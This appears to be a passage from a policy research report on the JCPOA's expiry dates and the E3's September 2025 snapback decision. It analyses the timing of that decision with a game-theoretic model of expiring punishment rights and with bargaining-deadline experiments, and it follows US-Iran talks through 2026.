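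The negotiators declared in the text that the deal should not be considered a precedent for any other state. That gave other governments a reply if a neighbour asked for the same terms, but it could not prevent the request. The UAE had already obtained confirmation that it could reopen its own promise not to enrich. Brookings cites this to show that even model agreements are temporary, but it also shows how easily one state could use another's permission to enrich to argue for its own.

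The sunsets were only one possible cause of hedging. Iran's neighbours would also have had reason to hedge without a deal, if Iran had kept expanding its programme as it did after 2019. Attributing hedging to the end dates in particular would require evidence that a government planned around 2031, and the deal did not last long enough for such plans to become visible.

### The attempt to remove the dates

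President Trump made this objection American policy in 2017, while international inspectors still judged that Iran was complying. At the UN that September, he called the deal an "embarrassment". His secretary of state, Rex Tillerson, said that one could "almost set the countdown clock" to the day Iran resumed its weapons programme, and Netanyahu demanded that the powers "fix it or nix it". Davenport objected that Tillerson and Netanyahu falsely implied that a single clause would end the whole deal at once.

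European governments partly agreed with the criticism but not with the remedy. French President Emmanuel Macron called the deal "not sufficient" but wanted to keep it and build on it. The parties were free to negotiate longer limits, but Iran was not obliged to accept them. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, said that if the others wanted an addendum, there had to be "an addendum on everything", meaning that Iran would want more concessions in return for longer limits.

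Trump wanted the limits extended without offering Iran anything in return. In January 2018 he threatened to leave the deal unless the Europeans agreed to a supplement under which the limits would not expire. American and European officials negotiated through the spring, and the end dates were the hardest point. The Europeans could threaten new sanctions if Iran expanded its programme after 2026 or 2031, but they could not change Iran's obligations without its consent. By threatening to punish lawful conduct, they would also have come close to breaking the deal themselves. Trump withdrew on 8 May, before the talks had finished.

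### What happened before the dates arrived

None of the main enrichment limits lasted until its end date. Iran began to exceed them in July 2019, about six and a half years before the centrifuge cap was due to end and eleven and a half years before the caps on enrichment level and stockpile were. By January 2026, when Iran could lawfully have started to expand, the United States and Israel had already bombed its key nuclear sites. The forecast that Iran would wait for the limits to expire and then begin a large, lawful build-up was therefore never tested.

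Once Iran ran advanced centrifuges and let its stockpile grow, its breakout time fell from a year to about a week. Breakout time is the remaining enrichment work divided by enrichment capacity, so it falls quickly when the work shrinks and the capacity rises together. This supports part of the case against the end dates, but the speed of the build-up is poor evidence of what a compliant Iran would have done after 2031. Iran was under heavy sanctions, could use enriched uranium as a bargaining chip, and had fewer inspectors watching it. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in July 2022 that the programme was "galloping ahead" and that his agency had "very limited visibility", according to The Iran Primer. In a lawful expansion, inspectors would have continued to monitor ore and centrifuge parts.

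Those who left the deal because of its end dates faced the programme they had feared, more than a decade early and with less monitoring. They can reply that Iran chose to exceed the limits, and that its speed in doing so shows how little protection there would have been in 2031. The reply has some force, but it also counts against leaving, because the limits were holding Iran's capacity back.

Some UN restrictions expired on schedule, including the arms embargo and travel bans in October 2020 and the missile restrictions on Transition Day in October 2023. The EU was also due to lift most of its remaining nuclear sanctions on Transition Day, but these were European law and stayed in force because the EU declined to change it. Britain kept its sanctions too. The E3 said they were responding to Iran's serious breaches since 2019 and would lift the sanctions if Iran complied in full. Iran's foreign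 ministry called the decision illegal and a breach of both the deal and Resolution 2231.

The text supported Iran, since the eight years ran whether or not it complied. Iran also argued that its breaches were a response to the American withdrawal, which the Europeans had never made up for. The E3 argued that a state can't ignore its own side of a deal and still insist that the other side keep to the timetable. In effect, they retroactively replaced the date with a condition for relaxing sanctions. They could do this only because the sanctions were their own, and they had no such control over the UN restrictions.

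The lapse of the UN's missile restrictions probably changed little at first. Valerie Lincy, who heads the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, told The Iran Primer that Iran had long flouted them and that many officials on the UN's list had moved to other jobs. She expected the harm to come later, because the lapse would signal that the minimum restrictions on Iran had been loosened just as it was exporting drones to Russia.

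### The argument returns in 2026

The war that began in February 2026 raised the same question again. Trump had demanded that Iran give up enrichment permanently. On 15 May he told reporters that "twenty years is enough", provided it was "a real 20 years", and complained that Iran's guarantees were too weak. Davenport and Rostampour (2026), in *Trump Says U.S., Iran Close to Deal*, report that Iran was willing to suspend enrichment, but not for 20 years. They say it rejected a permanent ban because it regards enrichment as its right under the NPT. Netanyahu still wanted Iran's enrichment sites dismantled and its enriched uranium removed.

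A month later, Trump had come down to 15 years. He told The New York Times that he could accept an arrangement of that length if Iran stayed permanently restricted to low-level enrichment afterwards, according to *Iran may continue low-level uranium enrichment, Trump says* (Poladova, 2026). The JCPOA also capped Iran's enrichment level for 15 years, but its 3.67 percent cap was a much looser limit than a complete halt. A 15-year halt starting in 2026 would have run until 2041.

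The permanent restriction would not solve the sunset problem if it limited only the enrichment level. The Bipartisan Policy Center estimated a breakout time of under three weeks even though it assumed Iran would start with uranium enriched to only 3.5 percent. The time was that short because of the size of the stockpile and the number of fast centrifuges. Unless the permanent restriction also covered those, Iran could keep enrichment low after 2041 and still be a few weeks from having enough material for a bomb.

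One plan also tried to address the complaint about early relief. Iran would dismantle its nuclear sites, stop enriching uranium for 15 to 20 years, and receive money in stages as it complied, according to Iran Herald's *Chance for Peace*, which cites CBS News. The memorandum that Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed on 17 June was much vaguer. Iran repeated its promise never to obtain nuclear weapons and agreed at least to dilute its enriched uranium on its own soil under IAEA supervision. The two sides left enrichment, and so the length of any suspension, to a final deal.

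The United States committed to ending all its sanctions on Iran, although the officials who had read the draft to journalists described the relief as a waiver, not a permanent end, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). The US Treasury quickly licensed Iranian oil sales until 21 August. Davenport (2026), in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*, notes that members of both American parties criticised the early relief and the vague nuclear promises. Trump faced much the same complaint that opponents had made about Obama's deal.

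The memorandum gave the negotiators 60 days, which both sides could agree to extend. Fighting resumed after about two weeks. Iran still wanted a suspension shorter than 15 years, and its spokesman said the June talks had not gone into nuclear details. The 60 days ran out on 17 August without a deal.

Since then the two governments have argued mostly about what must happen before they can discuss the nuclear programme. *U.S.-Iran talks yield little, raising odds of renewed combat* (Ravid, 2026) reports that in late September Iran told mediators it would consider nuclear concessions only after Washington returned to the June memorandum. Iran had also proposed a seven-step plan under which the United States would first end its naval blockade and allow oil sales, and Iran would reopen the Strait of Hormuz. Trump rejected it. Another round of Qatari mediation ended on 2 November without a breakthrough,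 according to The Jerusalem Post's *Qatari mediated US-Iran talks end with no breakthrough towards deal*. Iran's foreign ministry repeated that nuclear talks could resume only once it had verified that its conditions were met.

By 21 November Washington was asking for written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its enriched uranium and not resume enrichment, according to webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026). Trump had earlier asked for a "real" 20 years, but the report of this demand mentions no term, so the American position may have moved back towards a permanent ban. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, was willing to discuss the uranium enriched to 60 percent but not to send it abroad. He also doubted that an American promise would last, and asked what use an agreement would be if the other side violated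 it two months later and the war resumed.

On 5 December Araghchi told a conference in Qatar that talks were possible if Washington showed it was serious, and called the June memorandum an "available basis" for them, according to Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026). The same day, the commander of the Revolutionary Guards' navy said the Strait of Hormuz remained closed and vowed to break the American blockade.

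## How a right to punish changes as its expiry approaches

The JCPOA gave its parties ten years in which to restore UN sanctions through snapback. A government with a right like this may sensibly leave it unused for years and then use it in the last few weeks, even if only the date has changed. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how this can happen.

### A model of an expiring right

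Suppose one government, the holder, can impose a penalty on another, the target. In each period the holder either triggers the penalty or waits. Triggering is worth S to the holder and ends the game. If the holder waits, there is a probability p that the target agrees to a settlement worth D; otherwise the next period begins. After the last period the right is worth nothing.

In the last period, waiting is worth pD, where p is the chance of a settlement and D is its value. The holder therefore triggers the punishment if its value, S, is greater than pD.

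One period earlier, a holder that waits in vain can still trigger in the last period. If it would do so, waiting is worth

pD + (1 − p)S

This exceeds S by p(D − S), so the holder waits if it prefers a settlement to the penalty. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period.

A holder that values the penalty (S) above the settlement (D) triggers the penalty at once, and one that values it below pD lets the right lapse. If S lies between pD and D, the holder waits until the last period and then triggers the penalty. Expiry alone causes the trigger in this case, because the holder would have waited again if another period remained.

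If S = 4, D = 10 and p = 0.2, waiting is worth 2 in the last period, so the holder triggers the right and gets 4. In the period before, waiting is worth 2 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2, so the holder waits. One extra period would raise the value of the right from 4 to 5.2, so the holder would give up at most 1.2 for that extension.

| Periods left | Value of waiting | Value of triggering | Best choice | Chance the penalty is eventually used | Value of one extra period |
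|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | Trigger | 100% | 1.2 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 4 | Wait | 80% | 0.96 |
| 3 | 6.16 | 4 | Wait | 64% | 0.77 |
| 5 | 7.54 | 4 | Wait | 41% | 0.49 |
| 10 | 9.19 | 4 | Wait | 13% | 0.16 |

The longer a right to punish lasts, the less likely its holder is to use it, because the target has more chances to settle first. The holder gains little from an extension when expiry is far off and the most in the last period. It therefore has little reason to ask for one early, and if it needs the target's consent, the target can demand the most in return at the end.

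### The value of being able to wait

Companies face a similar choice when they consider an investment they cannot reverse. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) considers a firm that can build a factory for $800 and make one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with equal odds, and the interest rate is 10 percent. Building now is worth $300 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $386 in today's money, so the firm should wait even though building now would be profitable. The $86 difference is the value of being able to decide later.

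If the firm had to build today or never, it would build today. Pindyck gives an expiring patent or mineral lease as an example of when a firm cannot wait long. The investment is no better on the last day of the lease than it was before, but the firm can no longer wait. An expiring right to punish puts the same pressure on a government. A penalty can look like a poor choice for years and then become the best one available, only because the option to delay has run out.

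Pindyck compares the chance to invest to a financial option, which its owner gives up by exercising it. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) had already shown that investing as soon as benefits exceed costs is a mistake, because it ignores the loss of that option. Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) covers the subject at book length. A government that punishes as soon as punishment does more good than harm makes the same mistake if a settlement is still possible. It may also lose the chance to learn more, such as whether inspectors can confirm a suspected breach.

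Waiting can also do more harm than good. In Pindyck's example, the firm should build immediately if the factory costs less than $642, because it would lose more in revenue over the year than it would gain in flexibility. For the holder of a penalty, the main harm from delay may be that the target's weapons programme advances. If the holder loses c in each period it waits, it should wait before the last period only if p(D − S) is greater than c. With the numbers above, a holder that loses more than 1.2 per period should trigger the penalty immediately, however distant the expiry. A holder that waits until the final weeks is acting as though it loses fairly little by delaying.

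### A right that never expires

Without an end date, the holder in the example never reaches a last period, so it keeps waiting. Waiting works well if the chance of a settlement stays at 20 percent per period, since a settlement then arrives after five periods on average.

But the target settles partly because it fears the penalty. If it sees that the holder always prefers to wait, it has less to fear, and the chance of a settlement may fall. If that chance is 5 percent per period, the average wait is 20 periods. Waiting one more period is still worth 0.3 more than triggering the penalty, so a holder that loses little by delaying has no reason to stop waiting. It may never use its permanent right, and the target may come to ignore the threat.

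An end date makes the threat believable for a short time, because in the last period the target can work out that the holder would rather take 4 from the penalty than 2 from waiting. This is an argument for an expiry date, though the holder loses the right afterwards. The holder could instead keep a permanent right and announce its own deadline, but the target might reasonably suspect that the holder would move it.

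### What the target can do

In the model, the target settles at random. A real target can see that the holder has no reason to trigger the penalty before the last period, so it has little reason to settle before then either. Its best time to settle is just before the penalty, which leaves both governments negotiating in a hurry.

The target can also stall until the right expires. The holder triggers the penalty in the last period only if it puts the chance of a settlement below S/D, which is 40 percent in the example. A target that raises the holder's estimate above 40 percent escapes the penalty, and once the right has expired, the target no longer needs to settle. A new offer or an invitation to inspectors in the final weeks may be sincere or a way of stalling, and the holder often cannot tell which. If the penalty takes time to come into force, the target only has to keep the talks going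 until it is too late to trigger the penalty before the right expires.

The hope of an extension has a similar effect. Suppose the holder might get one more period, without giving anything in return, if it lets the last one pass without punishing. Waiting is then worth 2 plus 3.2 times the probability of the extension, so the holder waits if it thinks an extension is more than 62.5 percent likely. If no extension comes, it loses the right. *Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (2016) models bargainers who do not know exactly when their deadline will arrive. Rational bargainers copy the demands of obstinate ones and engage in brinkmanship, each hoping that the other will give way before time runs out.

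If the holder expects retaliation to lower S by more than 2, the penalty is worth less than waiting even in the last period, and the holder lets the right lapse. The target can also lower S by denying that the penalty is valid, as Iran did in 2025 with the support of China and Russia. If only half of the expected states apply the sanctions and the penalty loses half its value, S falls from 4 to 2 and the holder gains nothing by triggering. The resources needed to prepare a penalty also reduce its value, which is why the regulators in the British committee debate might stop using a power near its expiry, while the holder in the model uses its power only then.

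Once the holder has used a penalty that can be used only once, it can no longer threaten to use it, and the target has less to lose from further violations. The holder can still bargain by offering to lift the penalty, but only if it has the power to do so and the target believes the offer. The S in the model has to include all of this. A very damaging penalty may be worth little if the target responds by expelling inspectors, and one that does little immediate damage may still be worth using if it brings the target back to negotiations.

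### Threats near a known end

The model lets the holder punish only once, but governments usually deal with each other repeatedly and can answer cheating in many smaller ways. Game theorists have studied what happens to threats of such responses when everyone knows which round will be the last.

The standard worry, which Fearon set aside, is that cooperation unravels backwards from the last round. This worry applies fully to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated.

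Benoît and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, showed that the worry does not apply to every game. Under weak conditions, a long enough game with a fixed end can sustain almost any outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others can force on it. The main condition is that a single round has at least two stable outcomes, and that each player prefers one of them to another. An outcome is stable if no player would gain by changing only its own action. The players can then cooperate for most of the game and, if one of them cheats, finish with a stable outcome that the cheater likes less. A single prisoner's dilemma has only one stable outcome, in which both cheat, so the players have no worse ending to threaten.

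In *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games*, Benoît and Krishna (1998) divide a repeated game into a long main part and an "end-game". During most of the main part, players can punish cheating in later rounds. Near the end of the main part, too few rounds remain for this, and only the threat of a bad end-game can deter cheating. Their proof requires the threatened loss to exceed the number of these closing rounds times the most a player's payoff can vary in one round. If ordinary punishment stops working five rounds before the main part ends and a player's payoff can vary by 3 in each round, a threatened loss of more than 15 is enough.

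Whether a target cheats in the final months of an enforcement right depends partly on the relationship it expects with the other governments after the right expires. A target that hopes for trade, or fears penalties that will remain in force, still has something to lose by cheating. The American and European governments' own sanctions could have deterred Iran in this way after snapback lapsed. If the target expects the same hostility however it behaves, it has no such reason to hold back.

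Removing the end date does not guarantee cooperation either. In an endless game described by Benoît and Krishna, each player gets 2 per round if both cooperate and nothing if both cheat. A player who cheats alone gets 5, and the other loses 3. The players care less about the future as the game goes on, until each round matters only about half as much as the one before. All future cooperation is then worth about 2 × (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 2, while cheating now brings an extra 3. Cooperation must eventually fail, and because both players foresee this, it fails from the start. If a player who cheats alone gets 4 instead of 5, the extra gain is only 2 and cooperation can last. A permanent right to punish can likewise fail to deter a government that badly wants a weapon soon and cares little about sanctions ten years from now.

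These results assume that the players will carry out their threats. Punishment often hurts both players, so after a breach they may prefer to negotiate a new agreement instead. A player who expects this has less reason to comply. Benoît and Krishna (1993), in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, looked for outcomes that survive such renegotiation. As the game gets longer, the outcomes that survive are either a single outcome or a continuous range of outcomes in which neither player can gain without the other losing. Sanctions are vulnerable to this problem because the governments imposing them also give up trade.

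### Experiments with deadlines

Bargainers often settle at the last moment. Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth (2003), in *Bargaining under a deadline*, cite a sample of civil lawsuits in which 70 percent of cases settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13 percent on the day of the trial. They also cite 1988 laboratory work by Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker, in which changing the details of the bargaining affected what people agreed to much more than it affected the clustering of agreements near the deadline.

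Gneezy and colleagues tested experimentally how a deadline changes the terms of an agreement. A proposer offered a responder part of 25 tokens, each worth five cents. If the responder refused, the proposer could raise the offer by at least one token or walk away, leaving both with nothing. In theory, purely selfish players with no deadline should end with the responder getting 24 tokens, because the proposer always does better by offering one more than by walking away. With a deadline, the proposer can wait until the last second and make a final offer of one token.

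The experimenters recruited 96 people, mostly Boston-area undergraduates, and each played 25 games with changing partners. The average accepted offer was 13.3 tokens in groups with no deadline, 11.5 with a three-minute deadline and 10.5 with a one-minute deadline. The deadline therefore helped the player who could make the last offer, but by far less than the theory predicts. In a version where the proposer could turn to a second responder, a three-minute deadline reduced the average from 10.6 to 8.5.

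Games with a deadline also ended without a deal more often. The counts of agreements imply that bargaining failed in 13 percent of games without a deadline, 20 percent with a three-minute deadline and 22 percent with a one-minute deadline. Governments that rely on a deadline to produce a settlement may therefore end up with the penalty that both sides had hoped to avoid.

Some players carried out threats that made no financial sense. In the games without a deadline, responders turned down an offer of 13 tokens 128 times. In 25 of those cases the proposer ended up with nothing, although offering 14 might still have left it with 11. Governments may also punish out of anger, or to protect their reputation, when a calculation like the one in the model would favor letting the right lapse, so a target that relies on such a calculation is taking a risk.

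Before the deadline, players in these games lost nothing by waiting. Güth, Levati and Maciejovsky (2005), in *Deadline Effects in Sequential Bargaining*, found that people agreed earlier when the amount to be shared shrank over time. This fits the model, in which a holder that loses enough from each period of waiting does not wait until the last one. In an arms dispute, delay may hurt the holder but benefit a target that keeps enriching uranium.

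Gneezy and colleagues kept the stakes and the other rules the same, so they could attribute the changed offers to the deadline. Researchers cannot rerun a dispute between governments without its expiry date. In the experiment, though, students were dividing $1.25 per game in private with a stranger. They had no allies to consult or voters to face, and they could not use the minutes before the deadline to build anything.

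In the experiments, both players also got nothing if the deadline passed. When an enforcement right expires, the holder loses it and the target no longer faces the penalty. The experiments are therefore most relevant when the target expects the holder to trigger the penalty in time, because then both have something to lose by failing to agree. If the target thinks the holder will hesitate, it has reason to wait, and last-minute deals in the laboratory are weak evidence that it will settle. Governments can also agree to move their deadline, which the students could not do.

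## How the October 2025 deadline shaped the European decision

In the summer of 2025 the E3 had to decide whether to use snapback. It was due to expire on 18 October, but they had to make the decision before then.

### Counting back from 18 October

Under paragraph 12 of Resolution 2231, which the United Nations printed in its record of the 2015 vote, the old sanctions return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day following the complaint. Under paragraph 9, they outlive Termination Day only if they have already returned by then. Counting forward from different days gives:

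| Day of complaint | Sanctions return (00:00 GMT) | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August | 28 September | The day the E3 chose |
| 31 August | 1 October | Last day that finishes before Russia's Council presidency |
| 16 September | 17 October | Last day that clearly finishes before Termination Day |
| 17 September | 18 October | Sanctions return just as Termination Day begins |
| 18 September | 19 October | Termination Day is already over |

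The resolution does not specify the hour at which it expires, so a complaint on 17 September would have invited a dispute over the order of events at midnight. The last usable date was therefore 16 September, 32 days before the official deadline.

Russia argued that a government had to exhaust the JCPOA's own dispute process, which can take up to 35 days, before complaining to the Security Council. On that reading, a government that had not yet started the process would have had to begin even earlier, by 12 August. The E3 replied that they had started it in January 2020 and had since spent far longer on it than the deal required.

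The Council's calendar shortened the E3's time to act by another 16 days. The Council's presidency rotates monthly, and Russia, which sided with Iran, was to take over from South Korea on 1 October 2025. To finish the snapback process before then, the E3 had to submit their complaint by 31 August. The Soufan Center (2025) gives this as the reason for the end-of-August limit, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) warned that Russia could obstruct snapback "through the power of procedure".

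How Russia would have done this is less clear. Refusing to hold the vote would have achieved nothing, because the sanctions return if the Council adopts no resolution. But a Council president might have declared the complaint invalid, and there was a precedent. In August 2020 the United States tried to use snapback to stop the UN arms embargo on Iran from expiring that October. Its ambassador argued that the resolution's text still allowed it to do so (Craft, 2020, *The United States has an explicit right to initiate snapback*). The Council's president answered that Washington was no longer a participant in the deal, as Davenport recounts in Just Security, and the embargo lapsed on schedule.

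The same objection would have been harder to make against the E3, who were still participants, but they chose not to test it. On 14 July 2025, their foreign ministers and the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, agreed by phone to treat the end of August as the deadline for a nuclear deal, according to Axios' *Iran faces stiff sanctions if no deal by end of August* (2025).

### The plan for five more years

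In 2015 the six powers had foreseen that they might want snapback for longer. Jewish News' *UN Security Council unanimously backs Iranian nuclear deal* reported that they and the European Union had told the UN Secretary-General they "have agreed to extend" snapback by five years. If that were right, the October 2025 deadline would have been much less serious.

According to Security Council Report, the powers promised in a letter of 14 July 2015 only to seek a new Council resolution after ten years that would extend the snapback mechanism for another five. Iran was not among the senders. An extension to October 2030 would have covered almost the whole life of the enrichment cap, which was due to end in January 2031.

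Russia or China could veto a new resolution, so the plan depended on both still supporting it ten years later. Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted six days after the letter, has no clause extending snapback automatically. By 2025, Russia and China denied that the E3 could use snapback and proposed a six-month extension.

### An extension with conditions

In July 2025 the E3 offered Iran what their statement of 28 September called a "limited, one-time" extension of snapback (E3, 2025). In return, Iran had to resume direct talks with the United States without preconditions, meet its legal obligations to the IAEA, and deal with its stock of highly enriched uranium. Davenport says the extension was for six months, which would have moved Termination Day to 18 April 2026 and the last usable date for snapback to 17 March.

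In a letter to the UN on 8 August, the E3 (2025) explained that the proposed extension would give time to negotiate a new agreement "while maintaining the possibility" of restoring sanctions. Iran would therefore have made concessions for an extension that kept it exposed to a penalty otherwise due to expire in October.

Iranian officials gave several reasons for refusing an extension. Foreign minister Abbas Araghchi said on 20 August that if the Europeans had no right to use snapback, they had no right to extend its deadline either, according to The Express Tribune. Iran's top security official said the agreement was meant to be finished within ten years, Iran International reported. In a call with the E3, Araghchi reportedly showed some openness to an extension but said the Security Council had to decide.

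He was right about the procedure, since only the Council could change the date in its own resolution. Any of the five permanent members could veto a change. Russia and China could therefore block an extension that included the E3's conditions, and the Western permanent members could block one without those conditions.

On 24 August Russia circulated its own draft, which would have extended the resolution for six months and suspended any substantive Council discussion of the subject during that time. Security Council Report says several members, including the United States and European countries, objected that this would stop the E3 from triggering snapback during the extension. China and Russia later removed the suspension clause.

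European and Iranian diplomats met in Geneva on 25 August without agreeing on what Iran would do. The next day Iran announced that inspectors had returned and visited Bushehr, its working nuclear power station. *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran* (Davenport, 2025) explains that this did not satisfy the E3, who also wanted Iran to resume talks with Washington and account for its enriched uranium. Iran had not said when inspectors could return to the bombed sites. Its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had just called the nuclear issue "unsolvable" and suggested that Iran was not ready for direct talks on it.

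### The thirty days

The E3 complained to the Council on 28 August, three days before the deadline they had set themselves. Their UN envoys forwarded a letter in which the three foreign ministers invoked snapback (Beutin, Dharmadhikari and Woodward, 2025, *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025*). If nobody took further action, the sanctions would now return at the end of 27 September, whereas previously snapback would have lapsed on 18 October.

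The Council could still decide to stop the countdown, or the complaining states could stop it by reporting that Iran had resolved the problem. In either case, sanctions relief would continue. In their *Joint Statement by the Foreign Ministers of France, Germany and the United Kingdom* (2025), the E3 promised to use the thirty days to keep discussing the extension.

Until 16 September, the E3 could in principle have withdrawn their complaint and filed a new one if Iran broke its word. After that date, a new complaint would have come too late, so withdrawing the existing one would have meant giving up snapback permanently unless the Council had first postponed Termination Day.

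Araghchi thought the E3 would lose the right to trigger snapback whether or not they used it. Shafaq News' *Tehran dismisses European bid to trigger UN sanctions* (2025) quotes his 13 September post, in which he wrote that the correct expression for their position was "use it *and* lose it". He had a point, since the E3 could use snapback only once.

Iran's main move during the countdown was an agreement with the IAEA, which Araghchi and Rafael Grossi reached in Cairo on 9 September. The text stayed secret. Iran would reportedly submit a report on its highly enriched uranium and then negotiate how inspectors would visit its sites, apparently subject to approval by its Supreme National Security Council.

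The inspection agreement between the IAEA and Iran did not affect the thirty-day snapback countdown. Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) points out that the deal set no timeline for inspections to resume. Security Council Report says nobody could have verified Iran's compliance with it before the thirty days ran out. Tehran said the agreement gave inspectors no access for now and depended on avoiding snapback, according to Iran International's *Iran says no IAEA access yet, warns pact hinges on avoiding snapback* (2025).

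Each side wanted the other to act first, and the October deadline made this harder to settle. Iran could let inspectors in and shut them out again if the E3 disappointed it, but the E3 could not regain snapback if they gave it up in late September and Iran then disappointed them.

South Korea, as Council president, had introduced the required draft resolution on 8 September but delayed the vote while talks continued. On 17 September the E3 and the EU's foreign policy chief spoke to Araghchi without a breakthrough, and South Korea then scheduled the vote for 19 September.

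The draft resolution would have continued sanctions relief for Iran. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, nine Security Council members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The draft fell five votes short, so no veto was needed. The British representative said that adopting it would have permanently ended the six earlier sanctions resolutions and removed the issue from the Council's agenda.

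Talks continued during the UN General Assembly the following week, and the extensions on offer got shorter. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said Washington wanted all of Iran's enriched uranium in return for three months without sanctions, and France had proposed a similar deal for one month. He asked why Iran should accept "a noose around our neck each month", according to Naharnet's *UN sanctions on Iran set to return as nuclear diplomacy fades*.

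Araghchi suggested that Iran and France had made progress on a framework in their talks but that France could not get American approval for it. Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* notes that he gave no specifics. France's UN representative blamed Iran, which he said had refused to take concrete steps, including disclosing the location of 450 kilograms of enriched uranium. Outsiders cannot tell whether a deal was close without the texts of the proposals.

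### The six months that the Council rejected

On 26 September, one day before the countdown ended, the Council voted on the revised draft from China and Russia (2025). The draft proposed a "technical" extension to 18 April 2026, with the possibility of further extension. It encouraged Iran and the IAEA to keep working together and urged the original parties to resume negotiations, but required nothing from Iran in return.

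The vote was again 4 in favor and 9 against, with 2 abstentions. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025) records the members' reasons. Denmark would not extend the resolution unconditionally and objected that the draft did not call for full cooperation with the IAEA. Slovenia wanted precisely defined conditions, and Sierra Leone wanted steps with set dates. France said it would oppose the text unless Iran agreed to substantive negotiations. Russia answered that Iran had already made serious progress on the E3's requests, and cited the Cairo agreement and Iran's readiness to talk to Washington.

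Araghchi called this draft a "genuine endeavour" to keep diplomacy open. Iran had earlier insisted that the resolution end on time, but it was evidently willing to accept a later date if it did not have to make concessions in return.

For the E3, the draft was better than Russia's first version because it no longer suspended the Council's work. But it would have delayed the sanctions, according to Security Council Report's *Status Update since our September Forecast* (2025). Russia and China also still denied that the E3 had any right to restore them. The E3 would have given up a countdown with one day left for the chance to start another later, against the same objections. They also had no assurance that inspectors would be allowed back in.

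The sanctions returned at midnight GMT on the night of 27–28 September, which was 8 p.m. on the 27th in New York, so sources give both dates.

### How much the deadline explains

The E3 waited years after serious violations began, which is the best evidence that the deadline caused their decision. By November 2019 Iran had 372.3 kilograms of enriched uranium, more than the deal allowed, and had resumed enrichment at Fordow. The ministers cited both facts in their 2025 complaint. The E3 started the JCPOA's dispute process in January 2020 but then suspended it, and they still did not act after talks on reviving the deal collapsed in 2022.

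The E3 also cited the deadline themselves. They opened their letter of 8 August with the expiry date and argued that they "cannot let" the Council's decisions lapse without a solid agreement to replace them. In their complaint, they said they were acting "before the termination of provisions" of Resolution 2231. In the Council on 19 September, France's representative said the members would fail in their responsibility if they dropped the subject from their agenda, which would have happened on 18 October.

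But the situation in August 2025 was also far worse than in 2019. In May the IAEA had reported 408.6 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. That was over nine "significant quantities", the agency's term for roughly the amount with which a state might be able to make one bomb. No other state without nuclear weapons was producing such material. Iran's total stock had passed 8,400 kilograms, more than 40 times the limit. (The cap of 300 kilograms counts the fluorine in the gas, and comes to 202.8 kilograms of uranium.)

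In June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, and Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Iran said it had moved its uranium enriched to 60 percent after the first Israeli strikes, and it suspended cooperation with the agency. Until then the E3 could assume that inspectors were still counting the uranium, but now nobody outside Iran knew where it was. If the E3 had tolerated Iran's violations because inspectors could track the uranium, they would have had reason to stop waiting that summer whether or not their right to restore UN sanctions was about to expire.

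American pressure may also have influenced the decision, but at least some European officials wanted to keep snapback available for their own reasons. Iran's foreign ministry said the Europeans had acted out of obedience to Washington, in a statement collected in Iran Watch's *Press Statement on the Expiration of United Nations Security Council Resolution 2231* (2025). The United States did back snapback and could no longer trigger it alone. But Axios reported that in the summer some officials in the three European capitals were worried that Trump would press them not to use it, to protect his own talks with Iran.

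Inspectors lost access in June and the right was due to expire in October, so we cannot separate these causes by timing alone. The two extensions are better evidence. In the waiting model from the previous section, a holder that punishes only because time is running out should accept extra time if it has to give up nothing in return. On 26 September the E3 turned down a six-month extension that required no concession to Iran. But the extension carried risks, as Iran could have used the time to hide or enrich uranium without inspectors watching. In the model's terms, waiting had become more harmful or a settlement less likely, and either can justify a penalty long before the right expires.

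Iran's violations did not compel the E3 to act in September 2025. The E3 had offered to extend the deadline and kept the offer open until the end. They were prepared to wait at least another six months if inspectors were back and talks were under way, even though Iran would still have been breaching most of the deal's limits.

The expiry date and the loss of inspections together best explain the decision. The date, along with Russia's presidency of the Security Council, determined when the E3 acted and prevented them from postponing the decision. The loss of inspections explains why they chose to restore sanctions rather than let the right lapse or extend the deadline without conditions. If snapback had had no end date, they would probably have waited at least long enough to see whether the Cairo agreement got inspectors into the enrichment sites. It is hard to be more confident because the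 E3 had good reason to present their decision as a response to Iran's conduct, whatever they privately thought about the deadline.

### Two accounts of what expired

On 18 October, China, Iran and Russia told the UN that Resolution 2231 and all its provisions had ended that day. In a letter of the same date, Iran's Foreign Ministry (2025) argued that the September votes had shown "the absence of any consensus" on the E3's complaint, and that the Secretariat, the UN's permanent staff, had no authority to declare old sanctions back in force. The ministry also said that 121 members of the Non-Aligned Movement had called for the resolution to end on time.

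Russia's *Foreign Ministry Statement on Expiration of UN Security Council Resolution 2231* (2025) focuses more on the E3's own behaviour. It argues that a party that systematically violates an agreement cannot use its mechanisms. Iran makes the same argument, citing the missing economic benefits and the sanctions the Europeans kept in place in 2023.

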